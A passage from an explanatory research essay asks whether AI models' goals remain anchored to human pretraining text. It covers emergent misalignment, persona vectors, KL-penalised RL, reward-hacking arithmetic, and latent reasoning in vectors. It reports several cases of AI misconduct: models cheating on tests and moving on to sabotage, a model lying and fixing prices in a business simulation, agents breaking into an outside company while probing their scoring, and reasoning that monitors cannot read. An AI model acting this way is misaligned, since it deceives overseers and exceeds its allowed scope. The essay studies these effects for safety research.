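Most experiments change the text at the end of training, because fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than pretraining a new one. The best-known result is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned a chat model to write insecure code when asked for help with programming. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in larger models, and giving an innocent reason for the insecure code mostly prevented it, as in Anthropic's experiments on cheating.

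The persona selection model explains this as a change in which character the network simulates. Several groups have looked for that character inside the network. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They extracted features from the pretrained model and checked which ones became more active after the bad fine-tuning. A "toxic persona" feature predicted the misalignment best, and changing its strength made a model more or less misaligned. Since the feature came from the pretrained model, fine-tuning had apparently strengthened it rather than created it.

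The trait patterns that Chen and colleagues found are called persona vectors, and they are simpler to compute. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) sets out the method. A researcher asks a model to answer questions once under an instruction that brings out a trait and once under an instruction that suppresses it, and then subtracts the average activations at a chosen layer:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

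Adding the resulting vector v to each activation a while the model writes, giving a + αv, should strengthen the trait when α is positive and weaken it when α is negative. Chen and colleagues computed such a vector from instructions to be evil and to be kind, and found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) has since applied the method to 53 traits.

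Lu and colleagues found a direction for the Assistant in base models, called the Assistant Axis. This is good evidence that post-training doesn't build the Assistant from nothing. It is weaker evidence about where the character first came from, because recent web text contains many chatbot conversations, and a base model could have learned about assistants from those as well as from human professionals.

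A weakness of all these methods is that the subtraction picks up every difference between evil and kind replies, including tone, subject and vocabulary as well as malice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) therefore uses a similar vector to find relevant parts of the network, not to measure misalignment.

### Doubts about the persona explanation

Several papers from 2026 question how robust emergent misalignment is and whether a persona explains it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made it misaligned, as expected. Just 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to cure it, and it stayed well behaved even when the training on risky advice resumed.

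The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to similar lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could make a repaired model misaligned again. They also found that sudden turns in the direction of the weight changes didn't reliably match the model's behavior, although earlier work had taken such turns to mark the onset of misalignment. These results are strong evidence against claims of easy repair. They cast less doubt on emergent misalignment itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced, though they tested only one base model and mainly one dataset.

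Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They averaged the activations that the bad training examples produced in a model before fine-tuning, then measured how far the activation for each of 822 test questions was from that average. After fine-tuning, the questions closest to the average drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. The researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer. Both choices tend to strengthen a correlation, but the pattern appeared at many layers.

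The form of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that models trained on different bad datasets became misaligned in nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but nearly unrelated ones for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). In one test, 4.48% of the answers from a model trained on bad medical advice were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing an insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

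Their most pointed comparison was between the fine-tuned models and ordinary models instructed to be evil. They reasoned that the two should behave alike if emergent misalignment were just a switch to an evil character. In the fine-tuned models, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 on a wider set of questions, compared with −0.08 in the instructed models.

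The four instructed models behind that second average had correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69, so some had strong trends in opposite directions. A defender of the persona explanation can also argue that the character shouldn't appear equally everywhere. On the Bayesian account, a question that resembles the training examples is evidence about which character is speaking, so it should bring out the malicious one more often. *Conditional misalignment* supports this reading. It describes attempts to remove emergent misalignment by mixing in harmless data or by training on harmless data afterwards. The models then passed standard tests but still misbehaved when the context contained certain cues. Li and colleagues have a good case against a wholesale switch of character, but a weaker one against the idea that fine-tuning draws on characters at all.

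In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) consider another explanation, that fine-tuning may partly erase a model's safety training and let older habits from pretraining return. This fits what happened when they fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. Downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a smaller degree. Forgetting explains this more easily than the selection of a malicious character does, because good chemistry answers don't suggest a malicious author.

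Zhang and colleagues' evidence that habits come back from pretraining is modest. Question by question, the harmlessness scores of fine-tuned models and the pretrained models they came from had an average correlation of about 0.30, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. A model's activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted more, between 20% and 50% of the variation in its scores afterwards. They also tried different schedules for the size of the training steps, to see whether a model could learn the bad financial advice without becoming broadly worse. No schedule clearly reduced the broader harm at the same level of success on the training examples.

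The forgetting explanation and the persona explanation differ on what fine-tuning does, but in both, the bad behavior comes from what the network learned in pretraining. So the text-anchoring claim could still be true if the persona explanation is wrong and no coherent character is involved.

The transformer's contribution is less clear. Attention heads are parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and looked for the heads that contributed most to the misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Restoring the top five in the financial model to their original state reduced its misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%. A network without attention has no such heads, so any emergent misalignment in it would have to depend on other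 parts.

### Keeping the text and changing the network

Two kinds of language model differ substantially from the usual transformer. Recurrent models, including state-space models such as Mamba, don't look back at every earlier token. They compress what they have read into a state of fixed size and update it with each new token. In a simplified form, a Mamba layer computes

sₜ = A·sₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ and yₜ = C·sₜ + D·xₜ,

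where xₜ is the layer's input for the current token, sₜ is the state, and yₜ is the output. Mamba's main innovation was to let some of these multipliers depend on the input, so that the network can keep one word and discard the next.

Diffusion language models start with a text made of blanks and fill it in over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. Many of them use a transformer to fill in the blanks, so they differ from chat models mainly in how they learn and write, rather than in their architecture.

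*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) comes closest to an experiment with the text held fixed. It compares a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion. Both had learned from the same text collection, SlimPajama, and the researchers fine-tuned both on the same chat conversations. They then tried to steer the models on seven kinds of behavior relevant to safety, including sycophancy, refusal, a wish to survive, and willingness to let people change them. One question asks whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers want.

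The method was similar to persona vectors, with a separate vector for each behavior. Steering worked weakly in both networks. It changed the probability of an answer showing a survival instinct by up to 0.15 in Mamba, and the probability of making things up by up to 0.2 in BTLM, the largest effect in each model. It had little effect on sycophancy in either. Among larger models, the recurrent network RWKV responded less than a Llama transformer on some behaviors but more consistently, although those two weren't trained on the same text.

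Recurrent networks can also be steered through their state, which transformers lack. By adding a vector to RWKV's state just before it answered a request for a story about dogs, the researchers could make it write in French, or write about sullen, unwelcoming dogs. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A simple formula fitted only on questions without "Bob" could still recover the right answer from either network's activations, so both networks apparently still represented the right answer when they gave a false one.

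Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, gave several Mamba models problems that require an unstated intermediate step. They tried to read the missing concept from the recurrent state and, separately, from the residual stream, the running set of activations that passes from layer to layer. In Mamba-2, they could recover it more reliably from the state on all six kinds of problem. On arithmetic problems with several operations, the recovery score was 0.795 for the state and 0.460 for the residual stream, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tool built for transformers could therefore miss much of what such a network represents if it were applied only to the residual stream, where transformers keep their information.

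Changing those concepts was harder than reading them. If a model has identified a country as Brazil and is working out its language, replacing "Brazil" with "Mexico" inside the network should change the answer from Portuguese to Spanish. Often the models produced the edited concept itself instead, which here would be "Mexico". Wang and Reid warn that their models differ in size, training and ability, so their comparisons can't isolate the effect of architecture. They also studied concepts like countries, and a network that represents Mexico in a readable way may not represent its own preferences as readably.

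Results for diffusion models are similar. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in them, and that steering with those features often works better than in ordinary language models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) found that a single direction largely controls refusal in several diffusion models but does not reliably carry over to a left-to-right model. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) finds that the layers of the two kinds of model represent text differently, and notes that the effect of the training objective is hard to separate from the effects of architecture and starting weights.

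Directions often fail to carry over even between ordinary transformers, so a failure to carry over to a different architecture does not by itself show that the architecture represents safety differently. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on insecure code and found a direction in each that separated its activations from those of the original model almost perfectly. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the bad behavior. Syed then used a fitted linear map to translate directions from one model to another. Six of the twelve translated directions also reduced the behavior, by as much as 46 answers out of 115, but random directions of the same size worked about as well. The translated directions apparently disrupted the other model without affecting anything specific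 to misalignment.

The behavior in Syed's experiment was also rather mild. He counted replies that contained unrequested code or references to insecure programming, and these rose from 4 in 115 to between 43 and 76. That shows a narrow habit spreading to unrelated questions, which is only part of what people mean by emergent misalignment. All four models are transformers, though Syed describes them as different architectures.

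Nobody seems to have published a test of emergent misalignment in a purely recurrent or a diffusion language model. More surprisingly, nobody seems to have asked whether a transformer and another kind of network have the same preferences after the same pretraining and post-training. Paulo and colleagues had a suitable pair of models, but they only measured how far steering could change each model's answers. They didn't measure whether the answers agreed without steering, and two models that respond equally well to steering can still have opposite preferences.

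The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could have both networks rank the 500 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, compare the rankings, then fine-tune both on insecure code and see whether they change in the same way. They would need several training runs of each network to learn how much rankings vary by chance, and larger models than Paulo and colleagues had, because small models' preferences are too inconsistent to compare meaningfully. Until someone does this, the claim that a new architecture would leave goals much the same rests on general arguments about prediction and on the finding that recurrent networks represent and respond to similar things.

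### Do different networks converge on the same representations?

Broader research offers some indirect support. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when their architectures, training data and kinds of input differ. For instance, an image model and a language model might both represent cats as more similar to dogs than to trucks. If the hypothesis is right, a capable recurrent network would probably have much the same concepts as a transformer, including honesty, cruelty and helpfulness.

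Researchers can't test this by comparing activations number by number, because one network may use 2,000 numbers for each input and another 4,000, with no correspondence between them. They compare relationships instead. One common method gives both networks the same inputs and finds, for each input i, the k other inputs that each network places nearest to it. The agreement between networks A and B is

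the average over all inputs of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbors and the numerator counts the members they share. If each network lists ten neighbors for a picture of a cat and four appear on both lists, the agreement for that picture is 0.4. Other methods, such as centered kernel alignment, compare the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs, so that distant pairs count too.

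The evidence for some convergence is extensive. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging towards. Researchers mostly dispute how much of the similarity is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) points out that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the networks aren't becoming more alike. For example, researchers often compare many layers of one network with many layers of another and report the best match, so a larger network with more layers has more chances of a good match by luck.

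To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs so that the two networks' activations no longer belonged together, and measured how high the scores still were. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth of overall similarity with scale largely disappeared after this correction, but the growth in shared neighbors remained. So larger networks increasingly place the same things close together, but may not match in the distances between them or in the overall arrangement.

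Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers. They conclude that overall convergence has been neither established nor ruled out. Agreement about neighbors is the safer finding for now.

Other critics doubt that the hypothesis is precise enough to settle. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two networks can agree on one set of inputs and differ on another, so any finding of convergence applies only to the kind of input tested. A comparison based on captions of everyday photographs may reveal little about how two networks represent the chance to deceive their developers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring from similar representations that they all capture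 a single underlying reality.

### Why shared representations need not mean shared goals

Even complete convergence of representations would not show that two networks have the same goals. Suppose two networks represent every situation x by the same list of numbers, φ(x). One ranks situations by the score w · φ(x), where the weights w set how much each feature counts, and the other ranks them by −w · φ(x). Any measure of similarity between their representations will give a perfect score, but their goals are opposite because the situations one network ranks highest are those the other ranks lowest.

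Something like this artificial example happens in practice. The two models that Tice and colleagues trained with added synthetic documents had the same architecture and shared about 99% of their training text, so they probably represent most of the world in similar ways. On the article questions, one chose the bad action 9% of the time and the other 51%. The researchers have released both models, so others could measure how similar the models' representations are. High similarity would be strong evidence that these measures don't detect the differences that matter most for safety.

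The text-anchoring claim would fail for a new architecture that didn't learn concepts such as honesty or malice from human text, because post-training would have no human-like character to select. Convergence makes this failure less likely. But we can't infer from it which character training would select, or how strongly that character would govern the system's behavior.

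## Does more reinforcement learning weaken the influence of human text?

Developers of leading chat models still pretrain transformers on human writing, but they then train them with more and more reinforcement learning (RL). The text-anchoring claim could be true of a lightly tuned model and become false after enough RL. That depends on how far RL moves the model from its starting point, and on whether its goals change as much as its abilities.

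### The pull toward the starting model

The formula given earlier for RL from human feedback includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without it, the model may learn to exploit errors in the network that predicts human ratings, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Averaged over replies, the quantity to maximize is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a request x it equals

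KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

summed over all possible replies y. It is zero when both models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the new model favors replies that the old one rarely gave.

At the best possible setting, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. This requires r − β · log(π/π₀) to be the same for every reply, where r is the reply's reward. Solving for π gives

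π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence, which counts for more as β falls.

Suppose a coding model is 1,000 times as likely to make an honest attempt that fails the tests as to cheat in a way that passes them. Passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0.

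| β | Ideal odds after training |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 368 to 1 in favor of the honest failure |
| 0.2 | 7 to 1 in favor of the honest failure |
| 0.1 | 22 to 1 in favor of the cheat |
| 0.05 | About 485,000 to 1 in favor of the cheat |

Between the second and third rows, β only halves, but the model goes from mostly honest to mostly cheating. However small β gets, two replies that earn the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other as in the starting model. A reply the starting model could never give also stays impossible, although *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every sequence some probability, even if extremely small.

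If β is zero, the ideal model gives only the highest-scoring replies, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. When several replies tie for the highest score, the objective no longer favors one over another, so which of them the model gives depends on the training procedure.

The value of β can also mislead, because researchers sometimes replace π₀ with the current model partway through training. Each new round then multiplies the model's probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), before normalization, so ten rounds, each run to completion, have the same ideal result as one round with a tenth of the β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this equivalence and reports that such resets worked better in practice than gradually lowering β. A model could therefore train under a strong penalty throughout and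 still end up far from the model that learned from human text.

### Staying close without a penalty

Some recipes for RL on verifiable rewards drop the penalty altogether. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training without a penalty as, in theory, an infinitely strong update toward reward. It also observes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training early.

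Another reason RL tends to keep a model close to its starting point is that it learns from the model's own replies, so it mostly makes some existing behavior more common and some less. Supervised tuning pushes the model toward whatever examples the developers supply. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) illustrates the difference with a small network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. RL could settle on the correct labels that the network already favored, while supervised tuning moved it toward labels that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

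They also trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The RL had no KL penalty and rewarded only success. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed, whereas supervised models lost much of their earlier ability. Divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in the digit experiment. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, and some models that diverged more forgot less.

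Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the size nor the sparsity of weight changes consistently predicted forgetting, so counting the weights RL changes may not be a good way to measure its influence. The count is probably an even worse guide to goals, since adding a single vector to a model's activations can make the model noticeably more malicious.

### Does RL create abilities or draw them out?

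A model that stays close to its starting point might still learn to do new things. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

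On a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves one 5% of the time and the other 2% of the time. RL raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. RL models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

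Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was valid. In a small sample, the base model also gave high probability to the RL model's solutions. Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) did not preserve the base model's range. Single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but the score at 128 attempts was much lower.

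Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary RL has trouble going further. A common method has the model attempt a problem several times and gives each attempt an advantage of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

with a tiny constant added to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing. In groups of eight, a strategy that the model uses successfully once in 1,000 attempts will turn up in fewer than 1% of groups.

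Ordinary RL lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five starting models. Cai and colleagues then tried three rounds of training in which a teacher supplied worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability before RL resumed. This raised the share by 9.8 points. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model could solve more problems after training on a stronger model's written reasoning. In both cases the new abilities came at least partly from text, though people hadn't written it.

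Other results are more favorable to RL. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RL extended what a model could solve. Yue and colleagues, whose largest model had 32 billion weights, left open whether scaling up RL would change their result. Donoway and colleagues' small models, which seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch, show that training after pretraining can create an ability, even if reward alone would not have been enough.

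The distinction between drawing out an ability and creating one is also not very sharp. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will finish the job about once in 70,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a test that allows 256 attempts. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will finish the job about 60% of the time. The ability to do the whole job is practically new, even though the model could already do every step. Long agent tasks also require many steps in a row, and RL could similarly assemble human-like steps into a strategy that no human in the text would have followed.

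### A small divergence can hide a large change in goals

Most of this research measures skills, but the same numbers can say very little about goals. Take the earlier example in which post-training turned odds of nine to one on an honest Assistant into nine to one on a dishonest one. If RL does this without changing how either character writes, the divergence is

0.9 · log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76.

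With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.18, less than a fifth of the reward for one correct answer. By comparison, training a model to put every answer in a format it had used only 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 4.6, but might not change its character at all. A model can therefore stay close to the text predictor it came from, by Shenfeld and colleagues' measure, and still have different goals.

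The coin-flip test provides some evidence of such a change. The 88% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to "heads" came from a single prompt, but Marks and colleagues also ran a systematic version with 50 prompts. They paired each of five tasks the model liked with each of five it disliked, and assigned heads to each task in turn. The finished model, unlike its base model, favored the side of the coin assigned to the task it liked across many of these prompts.

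Post-training must have produced the difference, even though it appeared in text the model wrote in the user's voice, which post-training hardly covers. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the model may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. But the test compares a base model with a finished one, so it can't separate the effects of RL from those of supervised tuning. Running the 50 prompts on copies of the model saved between the phases would help separate them.

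The test is also better evidence of how widely the preferences apply than of where they came from. Most decent people in the pretraining text would also refuse to help poison a city's water supply. Post-training can make a preference affect everything a model writes even when the preference is entirely human. A stable preference that no character in the text was likely to have would be stronger evidence that RL had displaced the text's influence.

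### Does rewarding competence favor callousness?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that RL on verifiable rewards is more dangerous than RL from human feedback. He thinks RL from human feedback doesn't change the ratio of nice to treacherous assistants set by pretraining. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answers and rewards success however the model achieves it, so he expects this training to favor callous strategies over both nice behavior and harmless confusion.

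Byrnes imagines a tradeoff in which developers make models more competent but the ratio gets worse. Fixing faulty training tasks, where a model can succeed by lying or cheating, would reduce how much the ratio worsens for a given gain in competence. He doubts that the worsening can be eliminated, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. His modest evidence that the ratio is already getting worse consists of his theoretical argument and reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

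The formula for the ideal model helps identify when he would be right. Training on theorems won't favor a callous solver over an honest one who proves just as many, so callousness has to earn more reward on some other tasks. Suppose it earns an extra reward of 1 on 1% of tasks, the model can't tell which ones, and a single character has to handle all tasks. With β at 0.1, the ideal odds of the callous character rise by only about 11%. With β at 0.001, they rise by a factor of 22,000. Real training stops well short of the ideal, so these numbers aren't forecasts, but a flaw in a few tasks can matter a great deal when little holds the model to its starting point.

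Anthropic's November 2025 experiments on cheating are closer to a direct test, because they involved production RL, the kind of training the company uses for its actual models. Claude moved from cheating to sabotage, as Byrnes would expect. But it did not move on to sabotage when the prompts asked it to cheat, even though cheating was still rewarded. If RL had simply created a drive to win by any means, rewording the request should have made little difference. The result makes more sense if the model was still using what it had learned from text about cheats and about people who follow instructions.

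This is some of the best evidence that text continues to shape how RL changes a model's goals. It doesn't make the problem easy to fix, since a developer has to know that a task can be cheated before asking the model to cheat on it. It also doesn't show whether the same associations would survive much longer training.

Post-training grew during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that thinking of the assistant as a character became a worse way to predict its behavior. They describe this as an intuition and give no measurement to support it. They also work at the company that trains the model and helped develop the theory, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Such a test could take several models with increasing amounts of RL, have people predict each model's behavior from a description of its character, and check whether the predictions got worse.

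Even clearly ruthless behavior can be hard to classify. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it conspired with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Byrnes could count this as callous competence, but some human executives have done the same things, and the instruction to maximize profit may have prompted the model to act like one.

The text is also changing, since it now includes writing by and about earlier chatbots. If RL gave one generation of models an odd preference and people then wrote about it, the next generation could learn that preference through pretraining. Goals would still come from text, but some would have started in RL.

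### Characters for abilities that no human has

Even if RL keeps working through characters learned from human text, that text may not contain a suitable character for a superintelligence. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum essay, accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but argues that personas still can't make a superintelligence safe. The pretraining text contains no real examples of a mind far beyond human ability. A model that RL had made superintelligent would have to extrapolate how its character would behave if it were that capable, and people might not endorse the result.

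The essay gives the example of a robot that wants to make coffee and finds a baby in its way. A kind character would not think of kicking the baby, or would reject the idea after considering what would happen. This works because the character already understands babies and kicking. A superintelligence would face choices involving concepts that no human has ever had, and it isn't obvious how human kindness applies to them. People revise their values as they learn and reflect, but according to the essay, RL on programming and mathematics would probably change a character by a very different process.

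One reader replied that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no superintelligent role models either, so it's unfair to compare RL with an ideal process of growing up that nobody can describe. Another reader expected most of a model's motives to persist as it became more capable, because post-training would keep reinforcing them. On this view, the danger is a character that was only pretending to be good and stops pretending once it has enough power.

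The second reply is convincing about familiar choices, because getting better at mathematics doesn't erase a model's concept of cruelty. It is less convincing about the unfamiliar choices that are the essay's concern. Two characters that agree on every human question could disagree about those choices, and training could not have favored one character over the other. The pretraining text would still affect the outcome, but nobody could predict the outcome from the text.

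### What the 2026 incidents show about motive

Incidents outside planned experiments might reveal goals that researchers did not think to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged in August that the agents were mainly trying to understand how they were being scored.

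The agents' interest in the scoring may have come from RL, since an agent does better throughout that training if it can work out what the scoring program will accept, and few villains in fiction care about such things. But it could also have come from human text, since students study how examiners award marks, and a human contestant in a hacking competition might try to learn how the judges keep score. The agents may have investigated the scoring because they valued a high score for its own sake, because they wanted to learn the rules in order to complete their assignment, or because they were acting as a competitive character would.

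Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the same agents work that the agents believed nobody would score. If the agents still looked for a scoring system and neglected the work to find one, they would probably be pursuing the score itself. If they did the work, the assignment would better explain their earlier behavior. Comparing agents from different stages of RL would also show whether more RL makes such behavior more common, which a single incident can't establish.

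The break-in is better evidence of what the agents were willing to disregard. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so an attack alone reveals little about their character, but a conscientious contestant would not attack a company outside the contest. That disregard is consistent with Byrnes's prediction, though it could also come from confusion about where the test ended. To tell which, investigators need to know what the agents believed at the time, and the agents' written reasoning is often the most direct evidence of this.

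## What changes if a model reasons in vectors instead of words?

Investigators can read an agent's reasoning because current models have to put it into words. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and the top layer produces a vector, a list of several thousand numbers called the hidden state. The model uses this vector to choose the next token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack. Each layer can also use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, but only the chosen token returns from the top of the stack to the bottom. If a problem needs more steps in a row than the stack has layers, the model has to write some of them down.

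Latent reasoning lifts this restriction by carrying intermediate results forward as vectors. The two main ways of building it keep ordinary transformer layers, unlike state-space models, and the resulting models still learn from human text. If a model's goals come from that text, we would expect them to survive the change, unless reasoning in words helped keep them human-like.

### Feeding a vector back in

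Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Let hₜ be the hidden state at position t, e(x) the vector that stands for token x at the bottom of the network, and W the weights that turn a hidden state into a score for every token. An ordinary model draws its next token at random from the resulting probabilities and feeds it back in:

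xₜ₊₁ ~ softmax(W · hₜ), next input = e(xₜ₊₁).

Coconut skips the choice of a token:

next input = hₜ.

A marker after the question switches the model from words to vectors, and after a fixed number of vectors, another marker switches it back.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or two vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning remained. They scored the model only on the words that were left, so training pushed the vectors to help predict those words rather than restate the deleted steps.

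They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories such as "lempus". To solve a ProsQA puzzle, a model has to find a chain of facts that leads to the answer among many that don't.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering at once | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
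| Coconut's training, with blank tokens in place of the vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut without the gradual replacement of written steps | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut did much better than written reasoning on the puzzles. It did worse at arithmetic, though it used about a third as many tokens. Hao and colleagues think a vector can represent several paths at once, while a written step commits the model to one. To test this, they made the model switch to words early. In one puzzle, after one vector, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability of being the next step, at 0.33. After two vectors, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch.

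The fourth row makes this explanation less convincing. Blank tokens give a model extra time to compute but carry no results forward, and they did almost as well as vectors on the puzzles. Most of the improvement there must have come from the training schedule. On arithmetic, vectors scored ten points higher than blank tokens, so their content did matter.

### Running the same layers again

The other design repeats some layers before the model chooses each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divided a transformer into an opening block P, a core block R and a closing block C. For an input x, the model computes

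e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r, and p = C(sᵣ).

The state s₀ is random noise, r is the number of loops, and p holds the probabilities for the next token. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion weights in eight layers, but with 32 loops each token passes through the equivalent of 132 layers. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model would work with few or many.

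Given worked examples, Huginn solved about 35% of GSM8K problems when it looped 32 times and none when it looped once. The researchers also trained a comparison model that passed through the core only once. After each model had trained on 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 9.0% of the problems and the comparison model solved 1.8%. Because the comparison model also did far less computation per token, the result shows that looping improves performance for a given number of weights, but not that it beats an ordinary network that uses the same amount of computation.

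Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, took the idea further with Ouro, which repeats its whole stack. If M is the stack, a model with t loops computes

F⁽ᵗ⁾(x) = output(M(M(…M(embed(x))…))), with M applied t times.

A small gate can end the loops early when a token is easy. The two Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, mostly with four loops. The smaller one scored 82.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while Qwen3's base model with 4 billion weights scored 59.6%. On the knowledge exam MMLU, the smaller Ouro model scored 67.4% and the Qwen3 model 73.2%.

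Looping seems to help a network combine facts but not store more of them. In controlled tests, small networks stored about two bits per weight with or without loops. But when networks had to work out an arithmetic expression with 24 operations in one go, three layers looped four times got 92.2% right, while twelve separate layers got 34.8%.

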